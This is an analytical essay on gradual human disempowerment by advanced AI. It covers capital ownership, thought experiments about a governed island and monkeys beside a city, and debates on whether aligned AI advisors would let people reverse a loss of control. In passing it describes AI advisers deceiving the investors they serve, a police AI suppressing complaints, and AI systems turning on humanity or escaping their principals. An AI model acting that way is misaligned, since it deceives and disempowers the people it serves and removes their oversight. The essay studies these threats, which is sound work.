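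This could keep people comfortable, but their share of a fast-growing economy would shrink if they spent all their returns. If a woman has $100,000 that returns 25% a year and spends the full $25,000 every year, her fund never grows. If the economy grows 20% a year, her share of it is 38 times smaller after 20 years. To keep her share constant, she can spend only the part of the return that exceeds the economy's growth, which is $5,000 in the first year. After 20 years, her fund is worth about $3.8 million and she can spend about $192,000 a year. So the scheme could preserve people's share only if the rules made them reinvest most of their returns.

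Even then, a share of wealth may not bring much influence. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) argues that property can work as capital that gives its owner political power only if it is *discretionary property*, meaning that its holder is free to decide how to invest it. A share in a compulsory fund that chose its members' investments would not be discretionary property.

In *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge considers whether humanity could become a rentier class, living well on what AI produces because humans own the capital. He accepts that this is possible, and perhaps close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. But he doesn't think ownership will keep people in control, and he compares human owners to the 18th-century aristocracy. A landowner could keep all his land through the industrial revolution and still lose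 importance, because most of the growth was in factories that others owned.

Kulveit makes a related objection to the idea that everyone could own an index fund, which holds shares in many companies. He thinks an economy going through radical technological change would be hard to index. A fund might miss the fastest-growing companies because they are new or privately owned, and so grow by 15% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 20 years, its owners would be 16 times as rich but would have only 43% of their original share of the economy.

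Ownership also becomes riskier for people without wages to fall back on. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings to theft can still earn a living, which limits how much the theft can hurt her. A person who lives entirely on capital has no such protection.

Jeffrey Winters, whom Claassen cites, argues that even the wealthiest people in democracies rely on the state to protect their property. *Dos Capital*, an essay on economic forecasts for a world with advanced AI, finds no reason to expect property rights to stay meaningful if AI systems dominate. This seems premature if the systems are obedient, because they would enforce the law for as long as their principals wanted them to. The fear is reasonable if the systems have aims of their own, or if the governments that command them no longer need property owners.

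How much these objections matter depends on what people want their money for. A comment on *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI means artificial general intelligence) distinguishes money for material comfort from money for power over the future. Comfort could be very cheap. In year 20 of the example, 2.5% of output would restore everyone's original income. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution, together with private charity, might let even the poor "live like kings".

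People's power over the future depends more on their share of resources than on the amount they have. If two groups want to use the same galaxy for different things, being comfortable doesn't help either group get its way. Ownership therefore protects people fairly well against poverty, at least while states enforce it, but less well against losing influence.

### Does AI's gain have to be people's loss?

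The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, examines whether people must lose power if AI systems gain it. He distinguishes *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things. He writes about AI systems that actively seize power, but the distinction also applies when people lose power gradually.

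Power-over can be harmless, as when a good basketball coach directs a team with the players' consent and for their benefit. If it is illegitimate, Bales calls it *domination*, which always comes at someone's expense. Power-to need not come at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while giving patients more power over their own lives. So AI systems could become able to do more without people losing power.

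The argument needs a further step, such as AI systems taking resources that people also need. In the earlier example, growth lets both AI activities and people gain for about 12 years. But the supply of land is fixed, so people can't use a hectare for anything else if it goes to a data centre.

Bales also distinguishes *incapacitation*, where people can no longer build good everyday lives, from *disenfranchisement*, where humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Relative disempowerment is roughly disenfranchisement without incapacitation. In one of his examples, people keep most of Earth's resources and flourish as a society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which people have no say. The AI systems might leave Earth alone because they care about people a little, or because human weapons make taking Earth too dangerous.

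Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, because he thinks that depends partly on how undesirable the situation is. He mostly sets that question aside.

### A well-kept island

The question is easier to judge in a smaller example, where an AI administration looks after a million people on an island. They have good homes, excellent doctors and plenty of free time, and they can live and worship as they like. But they can't leave, replace the administration or change its policy. The administration uses the rest of the world for its own projects.

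*Gradual Disempowerment* would count this as an enormous loss of human potential even if the islanders live as well as people do today, because they can't direct resources towards goals they have chosen, such as replanting a forest on the mainland or settling another planet. How much is lost depends on what the administration does elsewhere. If it covers the continents with computers running calculations that nobody values, the loss is nearly total. If it happens to build what the islanders would have built, they lose only the ability to choose.

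The islanders also have no protection if their treatment gets worse. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the administration's policy becomes harmful, perhaps because of an error or because the island's land has become valuable. The chance that this happens within a century is 63%. People who could correct the policy within a year would have about one bad year per century on average. The islanders, who can never correct it, would average about 37. If the annual chance were only 0.1%, they would still average about five.

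A further objection is that the islanders' situation is bad even if the administration never does any harm. Bales cites the political philosopher Philip Pettit for the idea that power over someone is the ability to control them, whether or not anyone uses it. He also cites Robert Sparrow in connection with the argument that people should want to avoid domination by AI even if that power is never used.

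Morgan Luck defends the opposite view in a 2025 article subtitled "why being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad". Supporters of this view could argue that one voter among 50 million also has almost no effect on policy, and probably gets worse medical care than the islanders do. But voters can remove their government by acting together, which the million islanders can't do.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite Luck's article when discussing the hope that a superintelligence would adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. They reply that philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and that a superintelligence might understand those conclusions and still not act on them. If either doubt is justified,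 the islanders can't be sure that the administration will stay friendly, and the expected number of bad years matters again.

The commenter on *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* could accept a peaceful handover for a different reason, because AI systems that act as agents may deserve control over the future, just as human children do. If the administration's projects include AI systems with good lives of their own, the resources outside the island aren't wasted. This is a serious answer to the argument about lost potential, but it depends on whether AI systems can have lives that matter morally. Bales adds that if such systems already existed, it might be fair for them to have more say than people. That wouldn't show that people should want to create them.

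Now suppose that the islanders vote every ten years on whether to dismiss the administration, can reliably carry out the result, and always vote to keep the administration. Their daily lives are the same as before, but they are no longer permanently disempowered as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines it, because they have a realistic way to regain their influence. With a 1% annual risk of harmful treatment, they would expect about five bad years per century instead of 37, provided that they noticed the harm and voted the administration out. They could also resume any project they had given up.

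The first island is therefore a catastrophe mainly because its people can never change their minds. Some readers will still feel that the voters on the second island are missing something, since they decide almost nothing between votes. Those readers value influence for itself as well as for the protection it gives. Anyone who prefers the first island has to believe that people are more likely to dismiss a good administration by mistake than to need protection from a bad one.

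## Whether aligned AI advisors would let people notice and reverse the loss

Voting every ten years protects the islanders only if they notice that the administration has become harmful. An AI system loyal to each islander could watch the administration and warn her before the vote. Several critics of the 2025 account similarly argue that if AI systems are aligned with their users, people can ask them where things are heading and then change course.

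### What the optimistic argument needs

Carl Shulman made an early version of this argument in his comments on *What failure looks like*. He expected people to use fairly well-aligned AI to improve alignment further and to undo harms such as those from Facebook's pursuit of clicks.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, used the argument against the 2025 paper. He claims gradual disempowerment won't be an existential problem if developers solve single-single alignment. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and to choose something else if the answer is that humans would lose all their power. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, called this an obvious objection that it hadn't directly addressed.

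The argument has six premises:

1. A person has access to an AI system that is aligned with her, and not only with the company or government that runs it.
2. She asks it about the long run, or it raises the subject itself.
3. Its advice is competent and candid.
4. She believes the advice.
5. She still has enough leverage to act on it.
6. She acts in time.

If each premise held for 80% of people, independently of the others, all six would hold for about 26%. How much this matters depends on what people want the advice for. A shareholder who wants to keep her own shares needs only her own advisor, but a citizen who wants to change a law also needs other citizens to be well advised.

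Greenblatt mostly defends the weaker claim that *some* people would keep power. He thinks those people could cheaply keep everyone else alive, but says the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring. Even if he is right that not all humans would lose power, most people could still end up with very little influence.

### Who has an advisor, and who asks it

Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AI systems for advice. Kulveit asked who "we" referred to, because he doubts that today's systems are aligned with individual users.

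*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) suggests requiring AI developers to let outside companies align and fine-tune (further train) their models. Users could then choose an advisor from companies that compete to serve them. This would help someone who pays for her own advisor more than an employee who has to use her employer's.

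Greenblatt expects the people with the most to lose to ask AI advisors for advice. He thinks shareholders, board members and officials would be very interested in whether a change in structure would cost them their power. Selfishness would be enough to make them ask, without public spirit or coordination. He accepts that large groups might be deluded, and that people seizing power might deny others access to advisors. But he doesn't believe that very powerful people would fail to ask for advice before the organisations they run had managed to mislead them.

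One defender of the paper replied that asking AI advisors would be too slow, because once AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, a company that waits hours or weeks for people to decide won't survive. Greenblatt answered that he wasn't proposing that people decide everything themselves. An AI system could run the company while the directors occasionally asked whether they would still be in charge in ten years. The company would keep operating while they considered the answer, so asking once a year would barely slow it down. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, at least for people who already have power and a trustworthy system to ask.

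### Whether the advice would be good and candid

An honest advisor could still miss the problem. An earlier comment in the debate suggested that companies may build AI that excels at profitable work but is poor at spotting faults that take years to appear. Such a system could outperform people at most jobs and still be worse than a good historian at judging institutions. This weakens one possible reply, that there is no point in worrying about a loss that an AI system with human-level abilities can't foresee, because people can't foresee it either.

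A commenter called SoerenMind raised a related problem for Shulman's version. If people ask somewhat aligned systems to improve alignment, the systems may aim at the wrong thing. The plan is most plausible if people can check the solutions, but then supervising the systems would have been relatively easy anyway. Advice about where a government will be in 20 years is especially hard to check, because nobody will know whether it was right until then.

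Kulveit doubts that a competent advisor would be free to help. He imagines one politely telling its user that she is right to worry, and that avoiding disempowerment would take a massive reform of government. The advisor can't tell her how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned systems are watching it, so it offers her mental health advice instead.

Most political reform is legal, and an advisor could explain how to found a party, organise a strike or challenge a law in court. Kulveit's example is convincing only if legal routes no longer work, or if those who oversee the advisor treat ordinary opposition as subversion. The second condition is plausible because governments decide what counts as destabilising them, and a government that no longer needs its citizens may prefer a broad definition.

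AI companies could have a similar influence. Another commenter doubted that Claude would advise Anthropic's chief executive to pause AI development, even if that were the right decision. Anyone can ask the public version of a model a question like this, but the answer wouldn't show how an internal version advises the company's executives.

Even without such pressure, candour is hard to define. In a discussion of tests for sabotage by AI systems, Duvenaud argued that being misled is a matter of degree, and that people will usually be wrong about something important even after consulting an AI system at length. If developers instead judged advice by whether it led to the right decision, the AI system would be persuading people to do what *it* thought was right, and people would lose many chances to catch its mistakes.

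An advisor would also have to choose which of a person's wishes to serve. A man may want to know whether his pension is safe but not want his political beliefs questioned. One commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI system that satisfies people's preferences won't supply the wisdom those preferences lack. If the man most wants a quiet life, his advisor could respect that wish and be aligned in an ordinary sense while he drifted towards disaster. Developers could train it to prioritise wishes he would endorse on reflection, but the same commenter warned that such an advisor would change people by design, so developers would need to get its values right the first time.

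Kulveit shares the worry that helping people work out conflicting values could lead to almost any outcome, including very bad ones. He adds that current AI systems already give a lot of this help, sometimes with surprisingly sane results.

There is only indirect evidence on whether current models would be candid about slow political change. In *Who's in Charge?*, users gave high ratings to risky conversations, which suggests that training an advisor on user ratings could make it less candid. But the study didn't test whether a model would warn people that they were losing influence, or whether it would still do so if its operator was gaining that influence.

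### Whether people would listen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies to want truthful AI and to be able to get it. It would tell them that they were about to lose power. But he also constructs the strongest opposing story he can, in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but other people deny that these are more truthful and treat warnings from those systems' users as an attack on their own status. The popular systems become more reliable on questions that people can check but continue to play down future risks, so their good record makes the bad advice more believable.

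This could happen even if people trust AI a great deal. Duvenaud compares AI systems to Wikipedia, which he considers obviously biased on many political subjects but still the best source for most people. He expects people to rely on AI systems even though they know the systems are biased. In that case, people are at greater risk of believing comforting advisors than of ignoring their advisors.

Greenblatt's position doesn't require everyone to listen to AI advisors. Another participant defended it with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. Roughly, people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, so they should be able to keep about the same share of it. People who care about things other than influence will lose some of that share. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and uses all of it to influence the future, while people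 have 99% and use only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI then contributes 1 of the 10.9 units used for influence, which gives it about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

The participant applied the same reasoning to people who ignore good advice. If only 1% of people listened, humanity might lose about 99% of its influence over the future, but the loss would happen once and wouldn't be total. Those who listened could also help others listen. This reasoning works for influence that people can exercise with their own money, but much less well for elections, since 1% of voters can rarely change a government.

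### When everyone has read the report

The participant who doubted that Claude would recommend a pause compared an AI advisor to the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Governments have had detailed, authoritative warnings for years, but their collective response remains too small. A truthful AI system might be ignored in the same way.

His opponent thought the IPCC's reports were much less gloomy about the current path than this suggested, and asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so hard. Both points are fair, but the comparison needs only a gap between what governments know and what they do, not a complete failure of climate policy.

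The comparison with climate change is more useful for understanding leverage than belief. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion on cutting emissions and prevent $50 billion of damage worldwide, including 2% that would have fallen on the country itself. The world would gain a net $40 billion, but the country would pay $10 billion to save itself $1 billion. An AI advisor perfectly aligned with the country's narrow interests might advise against the plan. Better information can't solve this problem unless it also helps countries agree to share the costs.

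Greenblatt noted from the start that problems requiring coordination might be an exception to his argument. But he argues that leaders don't need to coordinate to keep their own power. A board that rejects a plan to put an unaccountable AI system in charge of the company gets most of the benefit itself. He expects shareholders and directors to vote against such plans, and he thinks the courts could deal with the few organisations that still adopted them. He adds that even if some of those organisations kept their resources, they would have only part of the world's total.

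The paper's defender who thought asking would be too slow also expected leaders who made such choices to lose their positions. Greenblatt's answer is strongest when refusing does little harm to those who refuse. It is weaker if the board refuses the plan and its company then loses customers to companies that accepted it, as in the earlier market example.

### From giving advice to acting

An AI *advisor* informs a person, who then acts herself, whereas an AI *representative* bargains, invests or votes for her. If a landlord is overcharging a tenant, an advisor tells her and she has to decide whether to complain. A representative may negotiate a lower rent before she hears about the problem.

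Greenblatt thinks a representative is better than advice if it is capable and really aligned with its principal. He presents advice as a fallback that would still help people who never bothered to get a representative. Davidson suggests that an AI system representing each person's political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing an automated state.

With a representative, people mostly no longer need to ask in time, find the advice convincing and act quickly, but they have to trust it more than an advisor. A tenant can compare her advisor's claims with what her neighbours pay, but she may never learn about a better deal that her representative failed to pursue. The defender of the paper also thought it would be irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence that it was aligned. He expected that evidence to be very expensive, which would give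 an advantage to people who did without it.

Another commenter preferred a *corrigible* system, by which he meant one that acts as an extension of its user rather than as an independent agent. He compared using it to walking on prosthetic legs rather than being carried in a sedan chair. He thought such a system would address disempowerment directly because its user would still make the decisions. Greenblatt agreed but said the paper's authors did not, and Duvenaud confirmed this in the discussion under Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the paper. According to Duvenaud, they claim that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems for people, though he says he isn't certain about this.

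### Diplomats in an arms race

Duvenaud tests the claim by imagining an arms race among several local governments, each with its own AI diplomat. He asks whether the diplomats could stop the race.

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose every year whether to restrain themselves or arm. The first number in each cell is A's benefit and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
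| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two governments choose only once whether to arm, each does better by arming, whatever the other does. Honest advisors would tell them this, and also that both would be better off if neither armed. Both governments might still arm, walking into the trap "with eyes wide open", as Duvenaud fears.

Repetition can change the result, and Davidson relies on this when he argues that a few leaders who deal with each other repeatedly could cooperate. Suppose both governments agree to restrain themselves, and each will arm permanently if it catches the other cheating. Each government values each year 10% less than the one before. It gets 3 a year while both keep the agreement. If it cheats, it gets 5 a year until the other catches it, and 1 a year after that. Averaged using those yearly weights, cheating is worth 2.87 a year if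 detection takes six years and 3.09 if it takes seven, so the agreement is stable only if each government would catch cheating within about six years.

AI could shorten the time it takes to detect hidden weapons by improving inspection, or lengthen it by improving concealment. Duvenaud's most important uncertainty is whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and the speed of detection is one way to make that question precise. Repeated interaction also offers little protection if a government can win outright before anyone catches it, because its rival then can't retaliate.

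Representatives have some advantages over advisors. They could negotiate thousands of inspection rules that no human minister would have time to read. But Duvenaud worries that more sophisticated diplomats might compete to commit themselves first. If one diplomat irrevocably commits to accepting no less than 80% of a disputed territory, the other has to choose between 20% and no agreement. If both make that commitment at the same time, no agreement is possible. He also suggests that a government with a less capable diplomat might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement because it fears the terms will eventually leave it powerless.

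AI advisors also need to know what the people they represent want. Duvenaud imagines a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI system for its own use. Some officials want it to care about world peace, and others want it to put domestic interests first. Its instructions are muddled, rival factions keep trying to edit them, and it ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. Giving each official a personally aligned AI representative doesn't settle this dispute, because each representative could loyally argue for different instructions.

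Greenblatt grants that a struggle in which everyone seeks power could in principle leave everyone with almost nothing, even if alignment is solved, but he doesn't see a very plausible case for this and doesn't think the paper provides one. A wasteful arms race wouldn't be enough, since the winners would still control what was left. The race would have to use up most of what people own or transfer control of it to something that no longer answers to them.

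The defender of the paper suggested how such a transfer might happen. An AI system that tries to do what its principal wants might honestly say that it can build a successor with a 90% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor would win the competition for its principal. A government afraid of losing might accept. If it accepted ten such offers and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be only 35%. Greenblatt thinks the risk of failing to align successors is closer to a one-time risk, so there would be far fewer gambles of this kind. But the example shows how an honest AI could help its principal take a risk that neither would take without competitors.

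### Monkeys beside a growing city

Duvenaud's other example is a population of monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who earnestly advocate for them. All important economic activity and decision-making happens between humans, and some humans, companies and governments care mainly about their own growth and security. The advocates see what is happening, but they can't always make as much money as humans who have no monkeys to represent. The monkeys gradually become a small constituency without much power. Companies bid for the forest and governments tax it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

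An advisor would be nearly useless to these monkeys. Even if it explained the city's plans so well that they understood them, they still could not appear in court or buy land. A representative could do both for them, so the example tests whether loyal representation is enough.

Suppose the forest is worth $100 million and earns $2 million a year from visitors. The monkeys pay an annual tax of 1% of its value, which starts at $1 million. As the city grows, the land's value rises by 10% a year, while the income from visitors stays the same. By year eight the tax is about $2.14 million, more than the forest earns. The representative can campaign for a lower tax, though the monkeys have few votes, or it can sell some of the land.

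Selling doesn't have to ruin the monkeys. Their representative could sell a tenth of the forest, which is now worth about $214 million, and invest the $21 million in the city's companies. Duvenaud's ending requires something else to go wrong, such as the monkeys' investments persistently doing worse than other people's or the city taking their property.

People also start in a much stronger position than the monkeys. They own the land and the companies, and they write the tax laws. Greenblatt expects AI representatives to be able to gather resources as well as systems with no human principal. If so, representing people would handicap them only slightly. The monkey example is therefore more useful for seeing what could happen once people have lost most of their property and votes than for showing that well-represented people would lose them.

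Uneven access to good advocates is a more immediate concern. If only the wealthiest tenth of monkeys had them, those monkeys might protect their own trees by supporting the sale of everyone else's. Most of the monkeys would then lose their homes even though every advocate was loyal. This is consistent with Greenblatt's claim that some people would keep power, and it shows why ordinary people might want more than that claim offers.

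### Leaving the problem to future AI

Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than an AI takeover or a coup. Because it happens gradually, people will understand it much better once it begins, and they will have powerful AI to help them respond unless the AI systems are severely misaligned. He concludes that it makes sense to put off much of the work on it.

Kulveit criticises this habit of leaving the problem to future AI in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay he published soon after the paper. He compares it to a shell game, the street trick of hiding a pea by moving it between cups, because people keep moving the hard part of the problem to somewhere they aren't looking. People asked about lost wages say that the state will redistribute income, and people asked why the state would do so say that aligned AI will find a solution. In an exchange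 about conflicting values, Kulveit also wrote that he doesn't trust the reply that this is just another problem to delegate to future systems.

His criticism is fair when nobody says which system will do the work, who will instruct it and why anyone will follow its advice. It is less fair to Davidson, who says which people he expects to ask AI for help and gives reasons to think they could cooperate. Duvenaud also accepts part of the argument for delegation. He agrees that AI systems aligned with one person or organisation will at some point naturally start working on the problem for them, and that this might be enough.

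Timing still matters, because people can lose leverage as they gain knowledge. In the earlier example of a growing economy, people would have much better evidence in year 18 than in year 10, but their share of income would have fallen from half to about 9%. Waiting is sensible only if people act early to protect the leverage they will need later, or if future advisors can help them achieve much more with a small amount of leverage.

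### The premise that carries the most weight

Leverage is the most important factor for most people. The islanders who have no vote, and the monkeys who have no court that hears them, would be just as powerless with candid and widely trusted advice. Powerful people already have leverage, so their position depends more on whether the systems they use are really aligned with them and tell them the truth. If both groups get good advice, leaders will probably protect themselves, and everyone else will depend on being able to organise. Duvenaud similarly says the main question is how hard it is to coordinate, and people might be fine if it's easy.

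Researchers could test fairly cheaply how candid AI advisors are. They could give AI models the records of an invented pension fund whose members are slowly losing control of it, ask for a routine review, and count how many reviews mention the loss. They would vary only whether the request comes from the members or the board. If a model warned of the loss in 80 of 100 reviews for the members but only 10 of 100 for the board, members who relied on the board's advisor would have good reason to get their own.

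Researchers could test coordination by having AI representatives negotiate simulated disputes in which cheating is possible and hard to detect. They would compare pairs of weak AIs, pairs of strong AIs and unequal pairs, and record how many reached agreements that both sides kept. If strong pairs did this more often than weak pairs, that would support Greenblatt's optimism, while a high failure rate among unequal pairs would support Duvenaud's worry about less sophisticated diplomats. The results might not carry over to real governments, which have armies and voters and can suffer actual losses.

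A trial in existing organisations would come closer to testing leverage. Researchers could take 200 housing cooperatives whose managers already use AI, randomly choose half of them, and give the residents there their own AI advisor. After two years, they would compare the two groups on how much residents knew about the managers' plans, how many plans they voted to change, and how many of those votes the managers carried out. If residents with an advisor knew much more than the others but changed no more decisions, an advisor alone would not be enough to give them leverage.

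## Whether the later accounts are still misalignment threat models

Whether the 2025 accounts describe misalignment depends on whether the word applies to the AI systems or to the whole arrangement of people and AI, so people who agree on every step of the story can disagree about what to call it. Suppose the residents of a housing cooperative have loyal AI advisors, but the managers ignore the residents' votes. The advisors are not at fault, and the managers' own AI may be doing what the managers ask. Someone could still say that the cooperative is misaligned with its residents.

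### Three tests

There are at least three ways to decide whether an account belongs under misalignment:

- *Cause*: does the harm need an AI system that is not trying to do what its principal wants?
- *Remedy*: would the harm fail to happen if every AI system in use had perfect intent alignment?
- *Outcome*: does the world end up steered by something other than human wishes?

The cause and remedy tests can give different answers. If a harm requires a misaligned AI, aligning every AI will prevent it. But aligned AI might also prevent harms that misalignment didn't cause, just as sprinklers can put out a fire started by faulty wiring. Shulman and Greenblatt expect people to use aligned AI to notice and reverse a loss of control, and hope it will help in this way.

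The outcome test needs a more exact definition, because people acting on their own wishes can produce results that nobody wanted, as drivers do in a traffic jam. Here, the test is whether any group of people, from a few owners to a whole electorate, could still change the world's overall direction if they wanted to. If no group could, something other than human wishes is determining that direction.

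| Account | Cause: needs a misaligned AI? | Remedy: would perfect intent alignment prevent it? | Outcome: steered by something other than human wishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part I (the "whimper") | In some cases | Mostly | Yes |
| Part II (the "bang") | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Production web | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, as Kulveit defends it | Disputed | Yes |
| Power concentration by human owners | No | No | No |

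Misalignment explains some of the failures in Part I but may not explain others, because the examples involve different principals. The investors' advisers deceive the people they work for, so they are misaligned. A police AI that suppresses complaints is misaligned if the chief wants less crime. If she only wants good figures, it is doing what she wants, and the citizens it fails are not its principal. Similarly, a company's AI that manipulates customers is doing what the owners want if they are happy to profit from it. Perfect intent alignment would protect the investors immediately, but it would help the citizens only if they had their own AI systems and enough power to act on what they learned.

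Part II of *What failure looks like* is the clearest case of misalignment, though one version is harder to classify. Christiano says his concern also applies if the influence-seeking reasoning is spread across an economy of interacting agents. Each agent might then pass a test of intent alignment while the pattern they form together keeps expanding. The 2019 post therefore contained a small part of the problem that later became the main subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

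Critch and his commenters disagreed about whether the companies in the production web could end up out of control if the AI running them were aligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a 2023 version of the story by Critch and Russell and describes it as matching its own scenario. In that version, the automated companies eventually have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". This doesn't require any AI to disobey its board. But the missing incentive is fatal only if nobody with authority over the companies wants to protect people for some other reason, and the commenters expected that shareholders would.

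For gradual disempowerment, the "no" on cause depends on which version of the argument one uses. Kulveit and his co-authors write that society can drift while each AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Following a specification is a weaker condition than intent alignment. An AI told to reduce reported crime follows its specification when it discourages victims from reporting, even if the police chief who wrote the specification would be appalled. Kulveit later claimed that his account works with systems that do what their developers want and approve of. That version excludes most such cases, so it supports the "no" better than the paper does.

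The remedy column assumes that developers align every system in use, not just that they know how to. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson considers a world where people solve technical alignment but choose not to make AI truthful or align it with human interests. If "solving alignment" means only that a method exists, even the failure in Part II could happen, because someone might deploy a misaligned system that was cheaper or faster.

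Power concentration fails all three tests. The AI systems obey their owners, and perfect intent alignment might make things worse, because an aligned AI army would carry out orders that human soldiers might refuse. The "no" on outcome is the most debatable. If 8,000 people directed the whole world economy, it would still follow human wishes, but only those of about one person in a million. In an online discussion of the two scenarios, one participant argued that they differ only in the agenda of whoever is in control, since most people are equally disempowered in both. If "human wishes" means most people's wishes, the "no" becomes a "yes".

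The later accounts don't all get the same answer, because Drago and Laine's default outcome belongs in the bottom row. Their intelligence curse is a misalignment threat model only if the outcome test counts most people's wishes. The Kulveit account passes the outcome test whether or not most people's wishes count, but it fails the cause test. The remaining disagreement is whether it passes the remedy test.

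### Whether the last step needs a misaligned AI

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Gradual Disempowerment* accepted most of the argument but thought it ended in an ordinary alignment failure. The commenter argued that people have long been losing influence to companies and bureaucracies, and have benefited from these systems despite their poor alignment. GDP growth, for instance, used to track what people wanted, but pursuing it while ignoring extreme inequality takes a country away from what a democracy is supposed to do. On this view, AI adds something distinctive only when the last people leave the decision loop, which requires AI systems that are misaligned or resist correction.

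The commenter also complained that Kulveit and his co-authors hadn't explained why solving technical alignment would solve the problem. The paper instead proposed keeping people involved in decisions, which the commenter thought wouldn't help if powerful misaligned systems were otherwise in charge.

One of the co-authors replied that organisations run by people can only do what people can think of and are willing to carry out, and that automation removes this limit even if every AI system is obedient. An automated bureaucracy could therefore do things that no human bureaucracy could, so the earlier steps matter more than the commenter allowed. But the co-author didn't explain in the reply how the people at the top would lose control of an obedient automated bureaucracy.

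That could happen without the system disobeying anyone if it outlasts its principal. Suppose a foundation owns a shipping company that an AI system runs. The last human trustee dies, and neither the foundation's charter nor the law requires anyone to replace her. The system keeps running the company as the charter instructs, and nobody is left who can give it new orders.

Kulveit and his co-authors mention that some AI systems may "effectively own themselves", and cite a 2016 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined groups of automated companies forming self-sufficient parts of the economy. The cause test gives no clear answer for such systems, because it depends on what the principal wants and they have no obvious principal. One ownerless shipping company would do little harm, though, and a government could require human trustees by law. The example shows that the last step is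 possible without misalignment, but not that it would happen across a whole economy.

### What the participants call it

In a footnote to *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and his co-authors define alignment, for AI systems and institutions alike, as the degree to which a system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. The paper's main chapters are called "Misaligned Economy", "Misaligned Culture" and "Misaligned States". It explicitly doesn't claim that today's institutions are just or satisfy people completely.

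This definition differs from Christiano's in more than scope. His depends on what a system is *trying* to do, while this one depends on how well the system satisfies people. An honest AI accountant that often makes mistakes is aligned by his definition but only partly aligned by this one. An AI accountant that does excellent work while secretly planning to steal from its client is misaligned by his definition, but it satisfies the client very well until the theft. Judging by satisfaction makes sense for an economy, which isn't trying to do anything. It is less useful for an AI system whose future behaviour depends on its motives.

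Kulveit and his co-authors also cite a precedent for treating institutions this way. In a 2021 paper, Leggett describes corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose" and argues that where regulation is weak, the law can oblige them to harm people if that benefits shareholders. If a company can be misaligned before it uses any AI, the 2025 account is about misalignment, but of a kind that machine learning researchers can't fix by changing how they train a model.

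Christiano used narrower categories in 2019. He put AI-powered propaganda among the "different problems not related to intent alignment per se", but thought that economies merging under a single AI would worsen his two problems. Wei Dai disagreed on both. Mergers between AI-run companies seemed to him a separate problem, and propaganda that drives people insane an extreme case of getting what you can measure.

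The cause test supports Christiano on both points. A propaganda system that does exactly what a campaign asks is aligned with the campaign. In Wei Dai's merger story, the AI that runs a country's economy eventually turns on humanity, which an intent-aligned system wouldn't do. But Wei Dai was right that the propaganda works like Part I, because in both cases AI becomes very good at persuasion, which is easy to measure. He also asked what anyone should do differently depending on the category. Christiano had already partly answered this, since he thought intent alignment might let people build AI systems that help with the other problems too. By the same reasoning, he would probably class the obedient version of gradual disempowerment as a different problem that alignment might help to solve.

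In what Mowshowitz calls Phase 1, people have to solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, and they lose everything if they fail. If they succeed, they reach Phase 2, where AI is better than people at nearly everything and they have to find a stable way to stay in control. They could instead accept losing control and try to make the result good anyway, which he considers possible but very hard. He stresses that Phase 2 can go badly even if no AI system disobeys, misunderstands its instructions or colludes with others.

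But Phase 1 ends when AI systems are aligned with a particular user and developer, and he recognises that this may not fully solve alignment. He also adds an assumption he thinks the 2025 paper leaves unstated, that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without direct control because owners who don't will lose. Many of these systems would have aims such as making as much money as possible. They would be misaligned if their owners wrote that aim down as a convenient stand-in for something else, but not if their owners want it pursued at any cost.

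The phases may also overlap. Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" is relative, just as AI researchers call a takeoff slow even if it lasts only a few years. Companies may hand work to AI systems without waiting for proof that the systems are aligned, so people could lose influence to institutions while developers are still trying to make the systems trustworthy.

80,000 Hours gives *Gradual Disempowerment* its own entry in its list of pressing problems. It says the problem could arise even if people stop AI systems from scheming or seeking power, which is a weaker condition than Kulveit's. A system that chases a poor measure of success meets that condition without being fully aligned. 80,000 Hours acknowledges disagreement about how the problem relates to alignment, and finds it hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI. Even so, a careers organisation can use the separate entry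 to tell historians, economists and sociologists that their training may be relevant.

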